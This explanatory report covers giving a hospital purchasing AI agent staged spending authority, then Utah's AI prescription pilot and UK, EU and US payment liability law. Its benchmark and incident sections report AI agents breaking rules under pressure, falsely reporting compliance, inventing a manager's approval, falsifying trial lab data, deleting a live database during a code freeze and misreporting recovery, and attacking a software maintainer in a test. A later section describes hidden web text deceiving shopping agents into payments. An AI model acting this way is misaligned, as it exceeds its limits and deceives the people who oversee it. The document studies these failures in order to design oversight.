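The agents had rarely overlooked the document. In 98.3% of the violations in the bottom right-hand cell, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 89% of a smaller sample examined by an AI judge, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

Individual models differed enormously from the averages. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues used a single agent framework and no proprietary models, so a hospital can't look up its own agent's rate in their results. But it can easily use the difference between the rows by repeating the rule on substitutes in the agent's instructions instead of leaving it only on page 14 of a purchasing policy. It should also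 ask what instructions the supplier has already given the agent, because half of the extra violations under pressure came before any reminder, when the agent had only its opening instructions telling it to keep going.

The hospital also should not grade the tests from the agent's own account. In the judged sample, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations. Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval a finance chief never gave, then presented it as fact. The researchers used the tools' logs to detect violations, and the hospital can use its purchasing system's log in the same way.

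Performance targets can also lead agents to break rules. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where an honest result would miss a target. In one, a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients a day and the database contained 30. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the changes data corrections. Across all scenarios, AI judges found serious violations in none of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, 21.2% of GPT-5.5's and 62.8% of Grok 4.20's. Most of the models that broke rules recognised their own conduct as unethical when the researchers asked them separately, so asking an agent whether it would break a rule is a poor substitute for testing it.

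The companies have since replaced several of these models, so their rates are weak evidence about the current ones. The comparison between generations remains more informative. Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios on older models from nine product families. The violation rate fell from the older model to the newer one in five families and rose in four. The two clearest changes were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

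### Tests with money

A spending limit is one of the simplest rules an agent can have, but agents don't reliably keep to it. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks. When the shopper stated a cap, 85% of the results stayed within it, but when the shopper asked to spend "around" an amount, only 49% fell within the intended range, often because the agent spent too little. The hospital should therefore write "no more than £15,000" rather than "about £15,000".

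Agents can also treat a limit as a target. In *LiveMACE* (2026), which evaluates trading agents, Qwen3-Max could hold no more than 15% of its portfolio in one asset. It had $10,000 and bought exactly $1,500 of the cryptocurrency ether. The price then rose, and by late evening the holding was 15.69% of the portfolio. At the hospital, a £1,995 order would go over the limit in the same way if the supplier later added a £10 fuel surcharge.

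An agent can also be wasteful without reaching a limit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models tended to keep spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed, when they could have warned the user early. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses, and every one paid some of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers. More than half of that money went on defective goods. The approved list protects the hospital from unlisted suppliers, but its tests should still include a listed supplier that sends 30 boxes and invoices for 40.

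These tests can also measure how much a control reduces an agent's useful work, which a hospital that counted only breaches would miss. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Every alert about the agents' conduct concerned an agent trading with itself. Software that rejected such orders eliminated the alerts, but one set of controls also cut Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. A written reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts, but Haiku traded less with no detectable improvement in its conduct.

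*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports better results for a fleet of agents with programmed trading rules. About 97.5% of losses stayed within the budgets the agents had declared, and one agent broke a position limit once. These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how a model would behave if the same limits were only in its prompt.

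### Three agents at work

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* that Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them and lost money. Some months later, newer models did much better there, with improved tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. But when the Wall Street Journal's staff tried the same system in their own office, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The improvement held only for the customers the newer models had already dealt with. A minimum price enforced by the till would have stopped the giveaways at both sites.

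In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change without his permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. The freeze had existed only as an instruction. Anyone who relies on a code freeze should test it by attempting a forbidden change while it is in force and checking whether something other than the agent stops it.

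The third case happened during a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't reduce the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

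### What 300 orders without a breach can prove

Suppose the hospital's agent places 300 orders and attempts no breach. If its true breach rate is *p* and the orders are independent, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 4.9%, so the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%. For *n* orders without an attempted breach, the exact 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

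| Orders without a breach | Highest breach rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence | Breaches a month at that rate, with 100 orders a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

One breach among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the hospital would then need roughly 175 more orders without a breach to bring it back to 1%.

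The calculation holds only for orders like those in the record. If 5 of the 300 came close to the £2,000 cap, the hospital has only five observations of how the agent behaves near the cap, and the breach rate for such orders could be as high as 45%. It also holds only if somebody would have noticed a breach, so orders that nobody checked for improper substitutions can't be counted as free of them.

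Repeated runs of the same scenario add less evidence than their number suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, each in two versions. Li and colleagues counted scenarios and, using a slightly stricter formula, put the upper limit on the violation rate at 8.81%. Treating all 80 runs as independent would have given about 4.5%. Likewise, the hospital would learn little from testing twenty copies of the same glove order, except how the agent handles that order.

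### Widening one term at a time

At 100 orders a month, 300 orders take the whole of a 90-day mandate. A hospital that demanded that much evidence before every small step would spend years on the trial, so it should ask for less evidence where a mistake would cost less. With a £500 cap and 100 clean orders, the worst plausible rate is three breaches a month, worth at most £1,500. One plan might be:

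| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing outside the test system | Staff check every result | Correct results at each limit and no attempted breach under pressure |
| 2 | Propose orders up to £500 with four suppliers | Staff approve each order | 100 clean orders |
| 3 | Place those orders itself | Staff review every order the same day | 100 clean orders |
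| 4 | The same | Staff review the most unusual orders and a random tenth of the rest | A month without a breach |
| 5 | Place orders up to £2,000 with the same four suppliers | Staff review every order over £500 | 60 clean orders over £500 |
| 6 | Place orders up to £2,000 with all 12 suppliers | Staff review every order with the eight new suppliers, then a sample | Regular review at each renewal |

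Each step changes either the agent's authority or the amount of review. If the hospital raised the cap and added eight suppliers in the same week, it wouldn't know which change caused a run of bad orders. The stages with full review should be short, since people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them.

A good record under a tight limit doesn't show what the agent will do with a looser one. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) includes 72 tasks that an agent can solve with cheap information. All three models compared spent more on these tasks as their budgets grew, though they didn't need to. When the hospital raises the cap to £2,000, it should therefore watch the average order value as well as breaches of the cap.

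After an attempted breach, the agent should go back a stage while somebody finds the cause. If two experienced buyers would have read the term as the agent did, the hospital needs to reword the mandate and repeat the relevant tests. A more serious breach, such as splitting an order that the system has just refused, justifies a return to the test system. Changing the language model also justifies a return, and it ends the old mandate anyway. The rises that Li and colleagues found between generations are a good reason not to credit a new model with its predecessor's record.

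### Utah's pilot of prescription renewals

Utah has used a staged grant for a decision that normally requires a medical licence. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the telehealth company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs. The system can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it can't change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It must refer complicated cases to a physician.

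The review becomes lighter in three phases:

1. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. They check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first two thresholds as applying to each group of medicines, which would require far more review. That would be a sensible change, because 250 good renewals of an allergy tablet are little evidence of how well the agent would handle a blood thinner. Even so, the state reduced the review in steps but granted almost the whole scope at the start.

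The review plan lists measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no score the system must reach before moving to the next phase. It also has no rule for going back a phase, although either side may end the agreement at any time. The sampling in the final phase could miss unsafe renewals. If 10 of 1,000 renewals in a month were unsafe, a random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 65%.

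The pilot's duration is unclear. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The signatures date from October 2025, but the state's medical licensing board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, and the service began that month. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. These results looked encouraging, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription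 Refills*, notes that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, and the company has used that figure in public.

Later figures, which journalists obtained from the state and Nonalgorithmic summarises, are less favourable. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That is a rate of about 0.6% if reviewers examined all 2,317 requests, and higher if they examined fewer. Doctronic reports no adverse events.

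Doctors objected early. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that eleven of the board's members called for a halt. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement rates alone can't show the system is safe to use independently.

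The ACP's point is strong, because the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, it and the physicians could agree on the wrong answer. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it can't, an abnormal blood test wouldn't lead it to refer the patient to a physician.

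The state has since started an outside evaluation, removed one drug from the list and asked for better access to records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an update for the licensing board, describes the system as generally overcautious and reports that reviewers agree with it as often as with each other. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the programme is expanding to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Ten volunteer clinicians were still reviewing Doctronic's figures in November, so the state widened the programme before it had checked the first results.

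### Approving changes and places in advance

Repeating every stage after each update would take the hospital months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reduces similar delays through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a medical device, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

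Suppose a program finds broken wrists on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version still finds 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. If the new version finds only 93%, the manufacturer can't release it. The manufacturer will normally need a new application to use the program on children if the FDA has authorised it only for adults. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

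The hospital could make a similar agreement with its supplier, allowing security fixes and small changes to the agent's tools to go live once the new version passes the same set of test orders. Replacing the language model is harder to approve in advance, because a new general-purpose model may behave differently in situations that no test order covers, whereas a wrist program has one task and a known right answer for each image.

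Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances each self-driving feature may operate. The company behind the vehicle remains answerable for it. Most of the scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to pilot driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

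Under the Act, the government can vary an authorisation as well as suspend or withdraw it. A car that drives poorly in heavy rain could lose its authority in rain and keep it on dry roads. The hospital can respond to a breach in the same way. If the agent keeps misreading one supplier's pack sizes, procurement can take that supplier off the list until somebody fixes the problem, while the agent keeps ordering from the other 11.

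## Proving what was authorised and deciding who bears the loss

Taking a supplier off the list prevents further mistakes but doesn't settle who pays for one already made. Suppose that on day 61 one of the 12 suppliers sends the hospital an invoice for £5,000 of dressings. The head of procurement says the agent was authorised to spend only £2,000 on an order, and the supplier says it received a valid order and has delivered the goods. The hospital and the supplier first have to establish what happened, and then apply rules that legislators wrote for human buyers.

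### The record of one order

| Question | What to keep for each order | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | The head of procurement's signature, and the hospital rule that lets that person grant it | The hospital |
| Which mandate was in force? | The exact version, and the time of every change or withdrawal | The hospital and its payment provider |
| Which agent acted? | The agent's identity, model version, instructions and tools | The agent's supplier, with a copy for the hospital |
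| What did it see? | The supplier's page, the price and the stock level at that moment | The purchasing system |
| What did it do? | The order, and any earlier attempts that the system refused | The purchasing system |
| Whom did it ask? | The question, the facts on the screen, the answer and the time | The purchasing system |
| What was the result? | The receipt, the delivery note and any complaint | The hospital and the seller |

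Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, gives a similar list and adds the agent's "instruction or reasoning path". An agent's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, since some models in Lee and colleagues' tests reported complying with a rule they had just broken. A copy of the supplier's page is more useful, because without it nobody can tell whether the agent misread the price or the supplier later raised it from £48 to £84.

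In England a supplier normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so deleting the log after 90 days is too soon. Keeping it for years creates a privacy risk. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that decision logs can reveal spending habits and financial vulnerability, and shouldn't become an uncontrolled store of sensitive data. The hospital could keep patients' names out of the order record and refer to each ward request by number.

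The Post Office scandal shows why the hospital needs its own copy. From 1999, British post offices used accounting software called Horizon, which sometimes reported shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on its figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants couldn't get the records that might have provided that evidence. A hospital that relied on its AI supplier's log would be in a similar position if it blamed the supplier's agent for a loss.

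### What a signature proves

If the hospital uses signed mandates and receipts of the kind AP2 defines, it can prove some of this without relying on anyone's memory. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the mandate's exact terms, and the receipt shows what the seller and the payment processor recorded. A £5,000 receipt against a £2,000 mandate is good evidence that the agent exceeded its authority.

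The signature doesn't prove that the right person was holding the phone, or that whoever signed understood the terms. A manager who has approved 40 similar screens may not notice that the latest one permits any supplier. The signature also doesn't prove that the agent chose well within those terms.

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank whose customer denies authorising a payment must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record that somebody used the customer's card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

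### Why the hospital may owe money for an order it never authorised

The agent's actual authority stopped at £2,000. With a human buyer, the supplier could still rely on apparent authority if the hospital had led it to believe that the buyer could spend more, for example by paying two earlier invoices for £5,000 without complaint.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. In *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the owner of a jewellery shop regularly paid for stock that his manager ordered. The manager left, ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay, because nobody had told the supplier that the manager had left. The hospital should therefore tell all 12 suppliers when it withdraws its agent's authority, even if it has already locked the agent's account.

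Showing suppliers the mandate protects the hospital, because a supplier that has read "£2,000 an order" can hardly claim it believed the limit was £5,000. AP2 gives up part of this protection for privacy, because a supplier may never see the cap on payments.

It is less certain that any of this applies to software. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), an English judge held that an automated insurance system could not be an agent in law, because only a person with a mind can be one. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) concludes that the law recognises no way to delegate payment authority to an AI agent without legal personality.

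Courts may instead treat the agent as the hospital's tool, like a fax machine, and the order as the hospital's own act. The supplier would then no longer need to prove apparent authority. The hospital could escape the contract only on narrower grounds, such as that the supplier knew the order was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court refused to treat the deals as void for mistake. It judged what the parties knew mainly by the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the software that profited.

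Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the same problem in July, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). He asked whether a principal is responsible at all times when the agent has no legal persona. If so, he said, principals may have to constrain their agents in ways that hinder innovation. This would be a fairly mild consequence for a hospital that already wants a £2,000 cap.

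The bigger loss is that neither the principal nor the outsider has an agent to sue. A human agent who claims authority he doesn't have must usually compensate the outsider who believed him, as the solicitors in *Yonge v Toynbee* had to. He also owes the principal loyalty and care. Software has no money and owes no duties, so these claims have to be made against the company that supplies it, whose duties depend mostly on its contract.

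### An agent that spends too much

If a shopper lets an agent spend up to £200 on a vacuum cleaner and it pays £450, payment law decides whether the bank has to refund the money. Getting a refund this way is often quicker than suing. Most of payment law's protections are for consumers.

If the shopper denies authorising the payment, it is generally for the bank to prove otherwise. If the bank can't, the shopper's own loss is usually small:

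| Payment | Most the customer normally loses | When the customer can lose more |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £35 | Fraud, or gross negligence with security details |
| EU, under the current directive, PSD2 | €50 | Much the same |
| US debit card or bank transfer | $50 | Late reporting, up to $500 or sometimes the full amount |
| US credit card | $50 | The user had actual, implied or apparent authority |

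In Britain a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The shopper can argue that this consent ended at £200. The bank can argue that the shopper agreed to treat any payment made with the agent's token as authorised, and that the limit was a private matter between the shopper and the AI company. The bank's argument is good if the limit existed only in a prompt, but poor if the bank held a signed mandate and could have refused the payment. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons points out that somebody has to work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before anyone can say who is liable.

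The bank might also blame the shopper for giving the agent a password. Ashurst notes that PSD2 requires customers to take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe, and suggests arranging the data so that the agent never receives them. But a bank that didn't require strong authentication for an unauthorised payment generally bears the loss, unless the customer acted fraudulently. This gives banks a reason to ask for a fingerprint for every payment, which defeats the purpose of a mandate.

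The American shopper is worse off. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it. The official commentary adds that if this person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which rules out software. That probably doesn't help the shopper, because either the AI company is the person and the shopper gave it access, or the agent is only a tool and the shopper made the payment.

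The American credit card rule also depends on apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for one aircraft, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The company had to pay because handing over the card had given him apparent authority with the fuel sellers. Under this rule, a limit known only to the cardholder and the user gives the cardholder little protection.

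The hospital has less protection than the shopper because British law lets a bank and a large business customer agree to drop several of these rules, including the £35 limit and the bank's burden of proof. The hospital should check its bank's terms before it gives an agent a way to pay.

### An agent that buys badly within its limits

If the agent pays £195 for a vacuum cleaner that another shop sells for £120, payment law in all three places offers no refund, because the shopper authorised the payment.

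Consumer law offers more protection. In the UK and the EU, a shopper can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though not goods made to order or food that spoils quickly. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so shoppers there depend on the shop's returns policy. If goods priced above £100 and up to £30,000 are faulty, a British credit card lender is liable along with the seller. Once the 14 days have passed, none of this covers a machine that works but was a bad buy. The hospital has no right to cancel even within the 14 days, because it is not a consumer.

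That leaves a claim against the AI company. In Britain, a firm that charges a consumer for a service must perform it with reasonable care and skill and can't contract out of that duty. The shopper would have to prove that a careful service would have found the £120 offer, which requires a record of what the agent saw. This duty may not apply if the agent is free to use. Few people would bring a claim over £75, so even a thousand such purchases would pose little risk to the company unless a regulator or a group of customers pursued them together.

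### An agent that a fraudster deceives

Linklaters' *Agentic payments* describes attackers who use deceptive instructions to make an agent send unauthorised payments or expose sensitive data. The law may treat those two outcomes very differently, even if the attacker used the same trick.

In the United States, if hidden text on a web page makes a shopper's agent reveal bank details and a fraudster uses them to withdraw money, the withdrawal looks unauthorised and the bank should refund it. If the text makes the agent send the money itself, the shopper probably bears the loss, as people do when a fraudster talks them into making a transfer.

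Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many consumers, very small businesses and small charities tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. If a fraudster deceives only a customer's shopping agent, the customer could argue that the agent stands in for them, while the bank could argue that nobody deceived its customer. The scheme doesn't cover card payments, which most shopping agents use.

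In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on an EU Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2 after a transition period. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up will have to compensate the bank. Lawmakers drafted the refund rule with deceived people in mind, and it seems not to cover an agent that falls for a fake shop. The Parliament also announced that a payment which a fraudster initiates or alters will count as unauthorised, and a shopper could argue that planted text "altered" the agent's payment.

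A British hospital is too large for the reimbursement scheme, but it might rely on *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). The Supreme Court held in that case that a bank must carry out a customer's clear instruction even if a fraudster has deceived the customer. But if the instruction comes from the customer's agent, and there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent is defrauding the customer, the bank must check with the customer before paying. The hospital's argument would be novel, because an AI agent that a fraudster has fooled isn't itself dishonest and may not be an agent in law.

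### The Direct Debit Guarantee

Britain already has a mandate, the Direct Debit, that makes the customer's bank bear the loss first. A customer who signs one lets an organisation such as an electricity company collect varying amounts from their account. The organisation must give notice of changes, normally ten working days ahead. If it or the bank makes a mistake, the bank must immediately refund the customer in full. The bank then recovers the money from the organisation, which had to promise to repay such refunds before joining the scheme.

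A similar guarantee for agents would suit cases like the £450 vacuum cleaner purchase. The bank would refund the shopper and claim the money from the AI company. Suppose a company's agents make a million payments a month, averaging £40, and one in 2,000 exceeds its mandate. Refunding all 500 in full would cost £20,000, or 2p a payment. A bank would also want to know that the company could survive a bad month. If a faulty update made 5% of that month's payments exceed their mandates, the refunds would cost £2 million.

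The guarantee covers errors in collecting payments, not disputes about whether the electricity was good value, so it wouldn't help with the £195 vacuum cleaner. It works partly because a bank has to sponsor each organisation that collects money, and whoever ran a guarantee for agents would need to vet AI companies in the same way. Some customers would claim refunds for purchases they regretted, but a signed mandate would make those claims easier to reject.

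### The Mills Review

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) is the fullest official attempt to list what is missing. Sheldon Mills led the review for Britain's FCA, which published it on 6 July. It drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers (FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, 2026).

Its seventh annex lists six building blocks for what it calls agentic finance: data, identity, authorisation and delegation, payments, liability, and supervision and audit. The UK has no registry of the companies that run AI agents, so a bank can't verify the identity of an agent that contacts it or distinguish it from an impostor. Card networks and technology companies are developing their own incompatible ways to identify agents, so withdrawing an agent's authority on one platform may leave it in force on another.

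The annex finds that current consent rules assume a person approves at the time of the transaction. Open banking consent requires somebody to click "approve", and Mills concludes that it can't accommodate an agent that acts days or weeks later. This is somewhat overstated for payments. The 2017 regulations let a payer consent to a series of payments, and British banks already offer variable recurring payments, in which the customer approves a payee once and sets limits per payment and per month. But the customer has to set these up separately for each payee. The hospital would need 12 consents, and if each allowed £20,000 a month, the total would be £240,000 a month. Mills is right that Britain has no standard way to delegate authority across many firms and products.

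On liability, the annex predicts that a firm which can't tell who will pay for a third-party agent's mistake will require its own human confirmation at each step. The review sketches who might be liable under five arrangements:

| Who controls the agent | Who might be liable |
|---|---|
| The maker of the phone's operating system | Mainly the financial firm, though the maker may share |
| An AI company | The financial firm, and the AI company for its own role as go-between |
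| A bank | The bank |
| The customer | The customer for where the agent sends the business, the financial firm for carrying it out |
| A comparison service | The service for where it sends the business, the financial firm for carrying it out |

Under the fourth row, a customer who chooses an agent they control would bear more of the loss when it picks the wrong provider. Yet Mills suggests that such an agent could protect people from manipulative sales tactics better than one a firm provides.

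The Mills review recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework, with mandates that state their scope, limits and how to withdraw them. It proposes building these mandates into open finance, the planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance and other products, but acknowledges that agents may be in use before open finance is.

### The FCA's guidance of 24 November

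The FCA has since explained in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) what it expects of firms under the existing rules. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. A firm whose customers use agents should work out how to tell whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liabilities it would take on by doing so.

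Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that a technology firm whose agent moves money or arranges borrowing must work out which of those activities need the FCA's approval, whatever the firm calls itself. This matters for refunds because customers of an unauthorised firm may have no access to the usual complaints and compensation schemes.

*FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the FCA describes several ways for consumers to grant authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. Consumers should also find out beforehand what protection applies if something goes wrong. This advice is sensible, but many people would struggle to follow it. In the Mills survey, only about two in five correctly identified their level of protection when they used general AI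 tools for financial advice. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that by 30 November the regulator had also outlined good and poor practice for firms.

The guidance makes banks responsible for checking an agent's authority but doesn't specify who pays if the check is wrong. A cautious bank could therefore reasonably ask the customer to confirm every payment, as Mills predicted, or refuse agents' payments altogether.

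### Who should pay

Banks mostly want to keep the present rules. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response on behalf of some 300 financial firms, favours applying existing frameworks to AI agents over adding new ones. UK Finance has also argued for years that technology companies should help pay for scams, because most scams start online. Banks can fairly say that they see a payment but not the conversation that led to it. This argument weakens as banks receive mandates in a form they can check.

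Under card rules, an online shop usually bears the loss from fraud, but the cardholder's bank bears it if the bank authenticated the buyer. A shop that has checked an agent's signed mandate and delivered the goods has good reason to want the same protection. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that only 41% of respondents had high confidence in the rules on liability. It also reports that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents. Shops therefore have to choose which to support before a common standard exists.

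Consumer groups argue that companies should refund the customer first and divide the cost among themselves afterwards. Which?, a British consumer organisation, campaigned for refunds for victims of bank-transfer scams on the grounds that banks can detect and stop fraud in ways their customers can't. Its European counterpart, BEUC, pressed for broad refund rights in the new EU regulation. The argument is stronger for AI agents, because the customer wasn't watching. In the Mills survey, 67% of people were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong.

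Technology companies tend to describe themselves as go-betweens. When OpenAI launched its first checkout feature in 2025, it said that the shop handled payment, delivery and returns while ChatGPT passed on information. CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology firms, objected to making platforms pay for scams under the EU regulation, partly because it thought the rule would push them to monitor everything users post. A company that only relays an order has a reasonable case for not bearing the loss, but that case is much less convincing if the company's agent chose the product, the shop and the price.

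Ashfords points out that the AI company, the wallet, the bank and the shop may each have a contract that describes it as a limited intermediary, leaving the customer with nobody responsible for the loss. Freshfields (2026) suggests that financial institutions should agree with agent developers on how to share the risk while the rules remain uncertain.

Linklaters reports that the Treasury wants clear legal rules and dispute mechanisms for agents' payments, and has asked how liability for unauthorised payments should change. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The Treasury expects industry to lead on technical standards but is open to legislation. Until clear rules exist, the hospital's best protection is a contract under which its AI supplier pays for any order outside the mandate,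 hands over its logs within days of a dispute and carries enough insurance to cover a month of heavy losses.
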